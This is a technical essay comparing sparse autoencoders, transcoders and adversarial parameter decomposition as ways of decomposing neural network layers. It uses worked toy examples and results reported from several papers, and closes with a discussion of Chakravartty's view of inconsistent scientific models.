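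One of several readers who disagreed with the essay objected that networks don't use human concepts like "red" or "square", so a researcher's job is to translate. The reader argued that adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later features gives the effect of "red", so nothing is lost by having the combined latents. The Apollo researchers answered that the same argument applies to neurons, which represent the activations with no error and can be combined to give every feature of the model. They said a decomposition is supposed to supply the right combinations, and a researcher who has to study later layers to find them has conceded the essay's point.

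I find this answer convincing against the strong version of the objection, but it leaves a weaker one standing.

A list of the human concepts a layer represents could be useful even if the network groups those concepts differently, and neurons don't provide such a list.

Other readers suggested testing each latent by intervention, reasoning that the network must use a latent if removing or strengthening it changes the network's behaviour as expected. The reply in the discussion was that a direction merely close to the right one would often pass this test too, and that the researcher has to know in advance what the right behaviour would be. The Apollo researchers also said that their argument wasn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

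The essay lists transcoders among the methods that make some use of the network's wider structure, but they avoid only part of the problem. One reader imagined an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data happen to lie on a curve. A transcoder would learn a latent for each stretch of the curve and predict the rotated stretch, even though the layer does nothing special with curves. The Apollo researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders have similar problems to SAEs.

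Transcoders can also learn combined features. Take a layer that writes a vector a with strength x₁ and a different vector b with strength x₂, and suppose that the only inputs in the data are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A transcoder with these three latents reproduces the layer perfectly on them:

- one with activation ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which writes a
- one with activation ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which writes b
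- one with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes a + b

Only one latent is active on each input, whereas an accurate description needs two on (1, 1). The transcoder is trained to match the layer's map, but only on inputs in the data, and its loss does not depend on what later layers do with y.

Something like this may happen in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that respond to common two-word phrases, such as "social security" or "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They chose the best transcoder latent for each of 1,500 phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. These phrases are a pattern in the data, so the transcoder could have found them whether or not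 the layer processes them as units.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, argues that the features a model uses don't need to form a dictionary for its activations. If true, this would be a problem for both methods.

### Comparisons on ordinary models

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced their transcoders in 2024 and expected them to do worse than SAEs, because a transcoder has to model the MLP's computation as well as find a sparse code. But on one layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods had about the same trade-off between sparsity and damage to the model's predictions.

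Paulo and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training the two kinds of dictionary on the same models and the same text. They also added a skip transcoder, which has an extra linear term:

y ≈ W_out·TopK(W_in·x) + W_skip·x

To score a latent, they had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of it from 40 pieces of text that activated it. The same model then used the description either to pick out other texts that activated the latent (detection) or to judge whether the words highlighted in them were the ones that activated it (fuzzing). The table shows their results for Pythia 160M, a small language model, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time.

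| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection score | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

Skip transcoders also beat SAEs on the larger models, though their lead on the interpretability scores was smaller. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder scored 84.6% on fuzzing against the SAE's 80.5%, and it increased the loss by 0.53% against the SAE's 1.60%. The plain transcoder's results were more mixed. It damaged Pythia's predictions slightly more than the SAE did, and the gap was wider with 64 active latents (1.46% against 0.79%). SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify texts.

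These scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, so they are evidence about response claims. They don't show that the SAE's latents are false. In the two-neuron layer, "surname" would get a perfect score as a description of A's latent, and so would "Polish surname" for one of B's latents. The advice to prefer transcoders therefore rests on their latents being easier to describe, which is a good practical reason but is not evidence against the SAE's claims about y. Shabalin, a co-author of both papers, has since suggested with Piotrowski that SAEs on MLP outputs may be the more promising basis for tracing circuits, although they didn't test this.

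The skip term also means that the latents describe only the part of the computation that the skip term doesn't capture. On non-negative inputs, the two-neuron layer's output is (x₁ + x₂)·v, which is linear in x, so a skip transcoder could reproduce the layer with W_skip alone and no active latents. A researcher who concluded from this that the layer has no features would be wrong.

*DifFRACT* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a different kind of network, the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], which processes image and text in parallel streams. The comparison covered three depths in each stream, with three SAEs and three transcoders at each of the six locations. Both had the same architecture and training, except that SAEs read the MLP's output and transcoders read its input. Transcoders had a similar or modestly better trade-off between error and sparsity at all six locations. So on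 ordinary networks, reading x instead of y seems to lose little accuracy and may improve it slightly.

### Which vectors does the layer add?

A and B were easy to reconcile because their researchers made claims about different things. Suppose researchers instead used both to identify the vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream. Both would give v for the two-neuron layer, but they can give conflicting results for a layer whose neurons write in different directions.

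Consider a layer with three neurons. Two write perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and the third writes c = (a + b)/√2. The layer can output a + b either because the first two neurons each have strength 1 or because the third has strength √2. An SAE encodes only the output, so it must give both cases the same code, even if its dictionary contains exactly these three vectors. The L1 penalty is lower for c alone (about 1.41) than for a and b together (2), so training favours the code that uses only c. A researcher who reads that code as a record of what the layer added will be wrong whenever the first two neurons produced the output. A transcoder can get both cases right because it encodes the layer's input, which differs between them.

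Korznikov and colleagues tested the two methods on this question with their story model, where the right answer is known. Its MLP layers compute V_out·TopK(ReLU(V_in·x)), so the methods should find the columns of V_out, one for each neuron. There is some reason to count these neurons as meaningful parts. When GPT-4o-mini described a sample of them and then used the descriptions to predict their activity, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

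On the middle layer, the transcoder's error was 0.010 of the output's variance and the SAE's was 0.038. The right baseline for the similarity scores given earlier, 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, is about 0.24 rather than zero. That is the average similarity between a given vector and the nearest of 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The SAE's score is roughly as far above that baseline as the transcoder's score is above the SAE's.

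The table gives results under several sparsity rules, averaged over three training runs. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Matryoshka training fits a series of nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
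| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the different targets. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with vectors that are geometrically convenient but have little to do with the mechanism, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs. This explanation fits the three-neuron example but doesn't fit their error figures very well. The SAE's error was almost four times the transcoder's, even though the true vectors would have allowed a perfect reconstruction with 8 active latents. So the SAE did badly at reconstruction too, which is what it was trained to do.

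A weak encoder is another possible explanation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that finding the right sparse code is hard even when the dictionary is known, and that an SAE's nearly linear encoder may not be able to do it. The story model's layer satisfies the SAE's assumption about the decoder, but nothing guarantees that one matrix multiplication and a TopK step can identify the 8 active neurons from y. The transcoder doesn't have this problem, because it could reproduce the layer exactly by copying V_in and V_out. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also does better with 4 or 16 active latents, when it can't copy the layer exactly. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since the true vectors are probably still close to the best solution in those cases.

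One could separate the two explanations by keeping y as the target and replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower, more accurate search for sparse codes. If the resulting dictionary matched the true vectors, the encoder caused the original mismatch. If it reconstructed y with almost no error but still used other vectors, the outputs alone don't determine the true ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that sparse codes are unique only under conditions such as low similarity between any two vectors in the dictionary, and nobody knows whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet them.

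The transcoder's answer was closer to the truth, but a similarity of 0.709 is well short of a match. Training a model to imitate a layer's computation doesn't guarantee that it will find the layer's parts, even if the model has the right form. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an MLP to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons as the original. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in the copy (a cosine similarity above 0.7). In a copy one-eighth as wide, the figure was 0.9%, although the copy still explained about 85% of the output's variance.

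It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the story model. The model is small, and its neurons mostly respond to surface patterns and simple story conventions. More importantly, Korznikov and colleagues built its layers to be sparse. An ordinary MLP's output is also a sum of known neuron vectors, but most of the neurons contribute on every token. Many neurons are polysemantic, so their vectors may not be the right parts to look for.

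Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the two methods may differ less in an ordinary layer. They trained SAEs and transcoders of the same size and sparsity on the output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In both, latents that copied a single neuron accounted for about a fifth of all activations. The comparison favours the SAEs, because they counted an SAE latent as a copy at a cosine similarity of 0.5 but required 0.7 for transcoders. They also found that the transcoders' remaining latents correspond poorly to the layer's local behaviour, so "closer to the truth" may hold only for some of a transcoder's latents.

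### Declining the question

Korznikov and colleagues say that recovering the true vectors is "the stated goal" of both methods. Many SAE researchers would accept this, since the superposition hypothesis led them to expect that the latents would be the network's own features. For them, the experiment is evidence against a claim they made.

Other researchers use an SAE to find out what a vector contains. To learn whether a layer's output carries information about a topic, or which texts produce similar outputs, they need only a code claim and some response claims. The experiment does not refute those claims. An SAE with 8 active latents still rebuilds the story model's outputs with an error of 0.038. An SAE can also describe the whole residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's linear term turns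 it into a model of the stream after the layer, but its latents still describe only what that one layer adds.

A researcher who takes this line can say that an output contains the pattern "red square", but not that the layer added a "red square" vector or that the layer has no separate part for "red". A's researcher would have to be just as careful. She could correctly say that the two-neuron layer's output has one feature, but saying that the layer itself has one feature would contradict B's researcher, who can point to two neurons.

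## How the training objective changes the claim

Two researchers can train dictionaries for the same layer on the same text and get different latents because they minimised different losses. Their choices of how to measure error and sparsity affect which dictionary is best.

### Error in the layer and error in the prediction

The losses so far have measured error at the layer. In end-to-end training, the loss instead measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction ŷ replaces the layer's output y. A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. If p is the original list and q is the new one, the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

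D(p, q) = Σ p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the divergence is zero when the lists are identical. The end-to-end loss is the average divergence plus a sparsity penalty.

Suppose a layer's output on some token is 10u + w, where u and w are perpendicular vectors of length one. Later layers ignore u. They use the strength along w to choose between two words, giving the first word a probability of 88% when the strength is 1 and 50% when it is 0. Two researchers each have room for one active latent. One keeps u, for a squared error of 1 and a divergence of 0.33. The other keeps w, for a squared error of 100 and a divergence of 0. Each dictionary is better by its own researcher's measure. The first researcher can truthfully say that she has described most of what the layer writes, and the second that she has kept what the model needs for this prediction. (Shabalin and Piotrowski's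 neurons, which beat transcoders on predictions and lost to them on FVU, are a real case of such a reversal.)

A low divergence doesn't show that the dictionary writes the same vectors as the layer. If later layers respond the same way to w and to some other vector w′, a dictionary that writes w′ instead of w also gets zero divergence.

### Counting latents, adding up activations and fixing the number

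The choice of sparsity penalty can also reverse a ranking, even between dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. In the two-neuron example, L0 ranks C above B and L1 ties them. Both belong to the family of penalties Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ. On (1, 1), the penalty is 1ᵖ + 1ᵖ = 2 for B and 2ᵖ for C, so C's is lower when p < 1 and B's is lower when p > 1.

| Penalty on (1, 1) | B | C | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
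| Number of active latents (the limit as p approaches 0) | 2 | 1 | C |
| Sum of activations (p = 1) | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Sum of squared activations (p = 2) | 2 | 4 | B |

The two dictionaries tie on (2, 0) and (0, 3) for any exponent. So C is better by the count and B by the sum of squares, but we learn nothing new about the layer from either result.

The squared penalty favors B, which matches the layer's real neurons, but it can favor pointless duplicates even more. If we replace C's latent with two identical copies, each at half strength, their penalty on (2, 0) is 1 + 1 = 2, while B's is 4. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that when p is above 1, a dictionary can always lower its penalty by splitting one active feature into many, which is why dictionary methods keep p at 1 or below.

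Researchers also use JumpReLU SAEs, which hold each latent at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. These SAEs are trained with an L0 penalty, which gives no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one called a straight-through estimator. TopK has no penalty, but the choice of k can still favour one dictionary over another. If k is 1, B must drop one of its two activations on (1, 1) and outputs v instead of 2v, while C is still exact. If k is 2, both are exact.

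A badly chosen k can also change the latents. Suppose a layer writes two perpendicular unit vectors, a and b. A third of tokens get a, a third get b, and a third get a + b. A dictionary with the latents a and b reconstructs every token exactly if k is 2, but if k is 1 it has a squared error of 1 on every a + b token. Changing the first latent to about 0.85a + 0.53b raises the error on the a tokens from 0 to 0.28 and lowers it on the a + b tokens from 1 to 0.11. No two latents give a lower total error when k is 1, so a well-trained dictionary will contain a mixture of a and b that the layer never writes.

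Setting k too high causes a different problem. Suppose that a and b never occur together, so one latent per token would be enough, but k is 2. Two latents along a − b/2 and b − a/2 also rebuild every token exactly, since a is 4/3 of the first vector plus 2/3 of the second, and b is 2/3 of the first plus 4/3 of the second. The loss is zero for both this pair and the true pair, so the training objective doesn't favor the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) is about this kind of failure and concludes that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

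The researcher with the tilted latent has still learned that her two vectors give the lowest error possible with one active latent per token. A colleague who set k to 2 and found a and b can accept that. If each claims only what her loss measured, their claims are about different things. The claims conflict if both researchers also say that their latents are the vectors the layer writes, because they are then estimating the same thing and at least one is wrong.

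### What an encoder can pick out

The encoder's design adds assumptions that don't appear in the error measure or the penalty. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) identifies these assumptions by examining which inputs can activate a given latent.

A latent with a ReLU encoder is active when a weighted sum of the input's entries exceeds some threshold, so the inputs that activate it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can respond to only one concept if that boundary separates all the vectors with the concept from all the others. JumpReLU has the same limitation. With TopK, a latent is active when its weighted sum is among the k largest, so the inputs that activate it also depend on the other latents. Ignoring constant offsets, doubling the input doubles every weighted sum and leaves the same latents active, so TopK can tell concepts apart by the angle of the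 vector but not by its length.

| Encoder | Assumption about concepts | Can it separate concepts that no flat boundary separates? | Can it give some concepts more latents than others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | No | Yes |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions | Partly, if they differ in angle | No |

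Some concepts in real networks seem to break these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite work on "onion" features, whose meaning depends on the length of a vector. If one concept is present at strengths between 1 and 2 along a direction and another at strengths above 2, no single flat boundary isolates the first, and angle can't distinguish them because it is the same for both. They also cite evidence that truth takes up a single direction while the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane. A ReLU SAE can use one latent for truth and several for the day, but a TopK SAE activates the same number of latents on every token.

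In experiments ranging from toy data to real model activations, SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. SpaDE, an encoder designed to allow both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, reportedly found concepts the others had missed. So a researcher who finds no latent for a concept in a ReLU SAE has learned little about whether the concept is there, unless she has reason to think a flat boundary could separate it.

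*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a broader distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. If a network represents the weekdays on a circle, a direction method can find a group of vectors whose combinations cover the plane containing the circle, while a point method can place landmarks around the circle itself. The two dictionaries might have no vector in common, but both descriptions can be true because the circle can lie in that plane and pass near those landmarks.

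### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Researchers usually do want to claim more than a low loss. They want to say that the latents are features of the model, and they support this with standard tests of a finished dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the tests. (Korznikov also led the story-model study, with different co-authors.)

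They began with artificial data whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, to match the data. When all the features were equally common, three kinds (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8, for only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

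The data and the dictionary size were the same throughout, so the difference between 99.9% and almost nothing comes from how each SAE enforces sparsity. The paper's suggested explanation is that the hard limit in TopK leaves training less room to find other ways of representing the data.

The second experiment compared SAEs trained on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, to three constrained versions. In the first, the directions that the latents write were random and fixed during training. In the second, these directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed. The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

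| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Written directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Written directions random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the latent most related to a topic, where guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test replaces some of the latent activations for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. In a fourth test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict when the latent was active. The SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 and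 the trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But their claim that the handicapped versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In their own significance tests, across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

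The second version is also less random than it sounds. By the paper's calculation, a direction that keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start has practically no chance of landing on any particular feature in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this version could have learned a lot about the model. The fixed random directions are a fairer test, and they did much worse on causal editing but nearly as well on probing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a topic such as sentiment by chance.

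The probing result most weakens the inference from good scores to real features, because directions that training never touched can score almost the same. It doesn't weaken the claim that an SAE gives a sparse code with a certain error, since the loss measures this and the trained SAEs were clearly better at it. The paper reports no tests on transcoders and notes that the size of the gaps may not carry over to them.

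### Splitting the weights into parts

SAEs and transcoders are new networks trained to reproduce activations of the original network. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the original network's own weights, and part of its loss directly tests whether the network uses the resulting parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

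The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = Σ U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part U_c·V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of its input with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts, and training keeps it small.

A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every part on every token. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 is unneeded, so it should be possible to remove it, or turn it down to any fraction of its strength, without changing the model's predictions. The researchers multiply each part by a mask:

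m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

Here r_c is any number from 0 to 1. Ideally, the predictions stay the same for every combination of r's. There are too many combinations to check, so the loss samples them in two ways: at random, and with an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts the r's to make the KL divergence as large as possible. The other terms of the loss penalise three things: Δ, the number of parts needed on each token, and parts that are needed very often. The last penalty encourages training to split a part that does two unrelated jobs.

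The first matrix in the two-neuron layer passes x₁ to the first neuron and x₂ to the second. We can split it into two "neuron parts", one for each neuron. We can also split it into a "sum part", which sends (x₁ + x₂)/2 to both neurons, and a "difference part", which sends (x₁ − x₂)/2 to the first neuron and −(x₁ − x₂)/2 to the second. Each pair adds up to the original matrix.

On the input (−2, −1), both neurons receive negative numbers and the layer outputs 0. The output is still 0 if we remove both the sum part and the difference part. But removing only the sum part leaves the neurons with −½ and ½, and the layer outputs ½v. The sum part therefore counts as needed under the rule that unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. Removing either neuron part, or both, doesn't change the output. The table shows how many parts of each kind are needed under this rule, worked out by hand.

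| Input | Layer's output | Neuron parts needed | Sum and difference parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3v | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2v | 1 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If positive and negative entries are equally common, an average of 1 neuron part is needed, compared with 1.5 of the sum and difference parts, so the neuron parts are the better choice, which agrees with B. In the surname data, no entry is ever negative, so the sum part alone reproduces every output and the difference part can be removed to any degree, which agrees with C. So even a method that starts from the weights gives an answer that depends on the inputs. The answer can also depend on the smaller terms of the loss. If every surname were purely Polish or purely English, both decompositions would need one part per word, and the penalty on frequently needed parts would favour the neuron parts.

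The rule about combinations is meant to exclude a trivial solution. For each text in the training data, a researcher could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and mark every other part as unneeded there. This lookup table would perfectly pass a test that only removed all the unneeded parts together, but it fails when some of them are left on, because they interfere. The rule also means that if one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still give approximately the right output on both.

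The adversary was a response to problems with earlier versions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used only random masks and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a modified version to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts, and suppressing one or two of them sharply reduced the probability of the right sport. They also warned that when the data cover so little of the model, training can write new computation into the unused parts, which would then not describe the original model. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on language models with random masks alone, an adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

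### The test on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of The Pile, a large text dataset. They then split its 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back) into up to 38,912 parts. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

The next table shows the model's loss on new text, where lower is better. Δ is left out of every row except the first. The last column shows the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

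| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it may look, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The paper compares this with a published figure of 10% for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a very large SAE, but notes that such comparisons across models are not very reliable.

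The decomposition did poorly on the strict criterion. When the adversary searched for a damaging mask, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.22 after 320. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts severely damages the model's predictions, and a long enough search finds them. The training aims to make these parts removable in any combination, but this decomposition achieves that only against a weak adversary.

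The paper argues that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An adversary could keep every inactive circuit whose noise is positive and remove those whose noise is negative, and the total could change the output even though no single circuit was doing anything useful. To limit this, the adversary has to use the same mask on a whole batch of texts. The paper leaves open how much robustness is enough. It suggests that a decomposition should survive the removals that someone studying or editing the model would realistically try. This is sensible for an editor, but it gives no fixed standard for deciding whether the parts are the network's own.

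### Matched objectives

Bushnaq and colleagues then compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the model's loss increased. They counted sparsity in three ways, because a rank-one part and a transcoder latent are different kinds of object. For a given sparsity, VPD increased the loss less on all three measures.

But VPD's loss measures divergence at the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained on squared error at each layer, so a test based on the model's predictions was bound to favor VPD. The comparison therefore used new transcoders trained with KL divergence on the final output, in three set-ups. In the first, all the layers are replaced and each transcoder reads the residual stream as the original model would have computed it. In the second, each transcoder reads a residual stream that contains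 the errors of the transcoders below it. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time. The table gives the increase in the model's loss for the per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| Trained on | Tested in the same set-up | Tested in a different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Stream with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
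| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three set-ups | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three set-ups |

The best transcoders beat VPD whenever the test matched their training and lost badly when it didn't. The first comparison therefore showed only that VPD preserves predictions better than transcoders that weren't trained to preserve them, which is a much weaker result than it appeared to be.

VPD's steady performance across the three set-ups still counts in its favour as evidence about mechanism. A transcoder that imitated its layer exactly would do equally well in all three. One that scores 0.32 on a stream full of errors from the transcoders below it, and about 2 on a clean stream, has partly learned to correct those errors. Some of what its latents write therefore serves to cancel them, which the original layer does not do. VPD's parts come from the model's own weights, and its training already exposes them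 to many partial removals.

The loss also affected how easy the transcoders' latents were to interpret. In the test, a language model saw several texts that activate a latent or part and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the one that doesn't. The transcoders trained on squared error did about as well as VPD, provided that parts with an importance below 0.1 didn't count as active. The transcoders trained end-to-end did worse than VPD. So a researcher who wants latents with coherent meanings and one who wants a replacement that preserves predictions may reasonably choose different losses, and end up with different latents for the same layer.

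If one researcher says that her latents have coherent meanings and another says that his dictionary keeps the model's predictions in the set-up he trained it for, both can be right. If he also says that his latents show what the MLP layer computes, he is relying on a loss that rewarded him for cancelling errors elsewhere. The VPD paper makes a larger claim too. It calls parts that meet all its criteria strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though a footnote adds that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. It also says that its measures of simplicity are stand-ins, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a part's computation is. Two parameter decompositions with different stand-ins could therefore give different parts, each the simplest by its own measure. If both sets of researchers called their parts the network's mechanisms, they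 would need evidence other than their losses to decide between them.

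## Whether a difference of question can remove every conflict

The researchers with A and B turned out to be answering different questions, and so did several other pairs who seemed to disagree. If this always happened, two good decompositions of one layer could never really conflict. Philosophers of science have argued about the same idea, because scientists often use models that seem to contradict each other. For example, physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain how it flows and as a collection of moving particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it, though water can't be both.

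### Chakravartty's argument

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that both models can still give us knowledge of what water is like. His argument has six steps:

1. Two models seem inconsistent when they give one system incompatible properties, such as being continuous and being made of particles.
2. The properties that scientists study are mostly dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Salt tends to dissolve in water, for example, but not if the water is already saturated.
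3. One thing can have many dispositions, and different conditions bring out different ones.
4. Facts about which behaviour occurs in which conditions don't depend on anyone's perspective. A scientist needs a particular experiment to discover that salt doesn't dissolve in saturated water, but the result is true for everyone.
5. To ask what something is like is to ask about its dispositions in some conditions as opposed to others.
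6. Models made for different conditions therefore answer different questions, and all their answers can be true.

Step 5 adapts an older idea about why-questions. Suppose someone asks why the American bank robber Willie Sutton robbed banks. If she means "rather than live honestly", the answer might be his unhappy childhood. If she means "rather than rob convenience stores", the answer is that banks have more money. Each answer is right for its own contrast, and the two are compatible. Chakravartty proposes that "what is water?" also has an unstated contrast, so he calls it a contrastive what-question.

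Step 2 matters most. "Water is continuous" doesn't describe a disposition, so Chakravartty has to replace it with "water behaves like a continuous medium when it flows". The replacement keeps what is useful about the model but gives up its literal description of what water is made of.

Chakravartty says only that "many" apparent incompatibilities dissolve in this way. To show that all of them do, he would also need to show that two models never give different answers about the same behaviour in the same conditions. But two models do give different answers whenever one of them is wrong.

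### The questions that A, B and C answer

An SAE on the layer's output can be used to answer questions like "why does rebuilding this output take this direction and not that one?" For the input (2, 0), the explanation based on A is that the output is 2v, which has no component along any direction perpendicular to v. A transcoder can be used to answer questions like "why did this input, and not that one, activate the latent?" B's first latent is active on (2, 0) and inactive on (0, 3) because x₁ is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A can't be used to answer the second question because its code depends only on the output, but the explanation based on A doesn't conflict with the one based on B.

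Brain scans are a similar case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes how CAT scans use X-rays to show the brain's structure, while PET scans use gamma rays to show its activity. The images differ because they record different things about the same brain.

B and C are harder to reconcile, since both are transcoders and answer the same kind of question. Chakravartty would look for a difference in conditions, and there is one. C's researcher could be asking what the layer does on inputs with no negative entry, as opposed to other inputs. She would answer that the layer adds the two entries and writes the sum along v. B's researcher can agree, and this is a fact about the layer, much as it's a fact about water that it behaves like a continuous medium when it flows.

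But suppose C's researcher means her answer to cover all inputs. The layer writes v on (1, −1) and nothing on (−1, −1). B's researcher explains this difference by noting that the first input has a positive entry and the second doesn't. C outputs nothing on either input, so C's researcher must deny that there is a difference to explain, and running the layer shows that she's wrong. Both researchers are describing the same behaviour on the same inputs, so no further contrast could separate their claims.

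C's researcher might reply that she was describing the layer's parts rather than its behaviour. But a claim about parts also implies how the layer would behave if someone interfered with them. If the layer were a single indivisible unit, silencing either neuron on (1, 1) would remove all of the output or none of it, but it removes half.

### Truth within a perspective

Chakravartty mainly argues against a stronger view, which he calls perspectivism. Ronald Giere, the philosopher most closely associated with it, wrote that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". Chakravartty distinguishes two versions. In the first, facts may hold independently of any perspective, but we can't know them. In the second, there are no such facts. He argues that the second would make the world itself contradictory, with water both continuous and made of particles, and reports that Giere prefers something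 like the first. *Perspectives and quantum mechanics* describes a related view, that apparently incompatible theories don't conflict, because they offer different perspectives on their subject.

A strong perspectivist would say that A's answer is true from the SAE's perspective and B's from the transcoder's. This does little harm, since the answers are compatible anyway. For B and C, she would have to say that the layer writes v on (1, −1) from B's perspective and nothing from C's. That is hard to believe about a neural network, because anyone can calculate the layer's output, ReLU(1)·v + ReLU(−1)·v = v, without using either dictionary.

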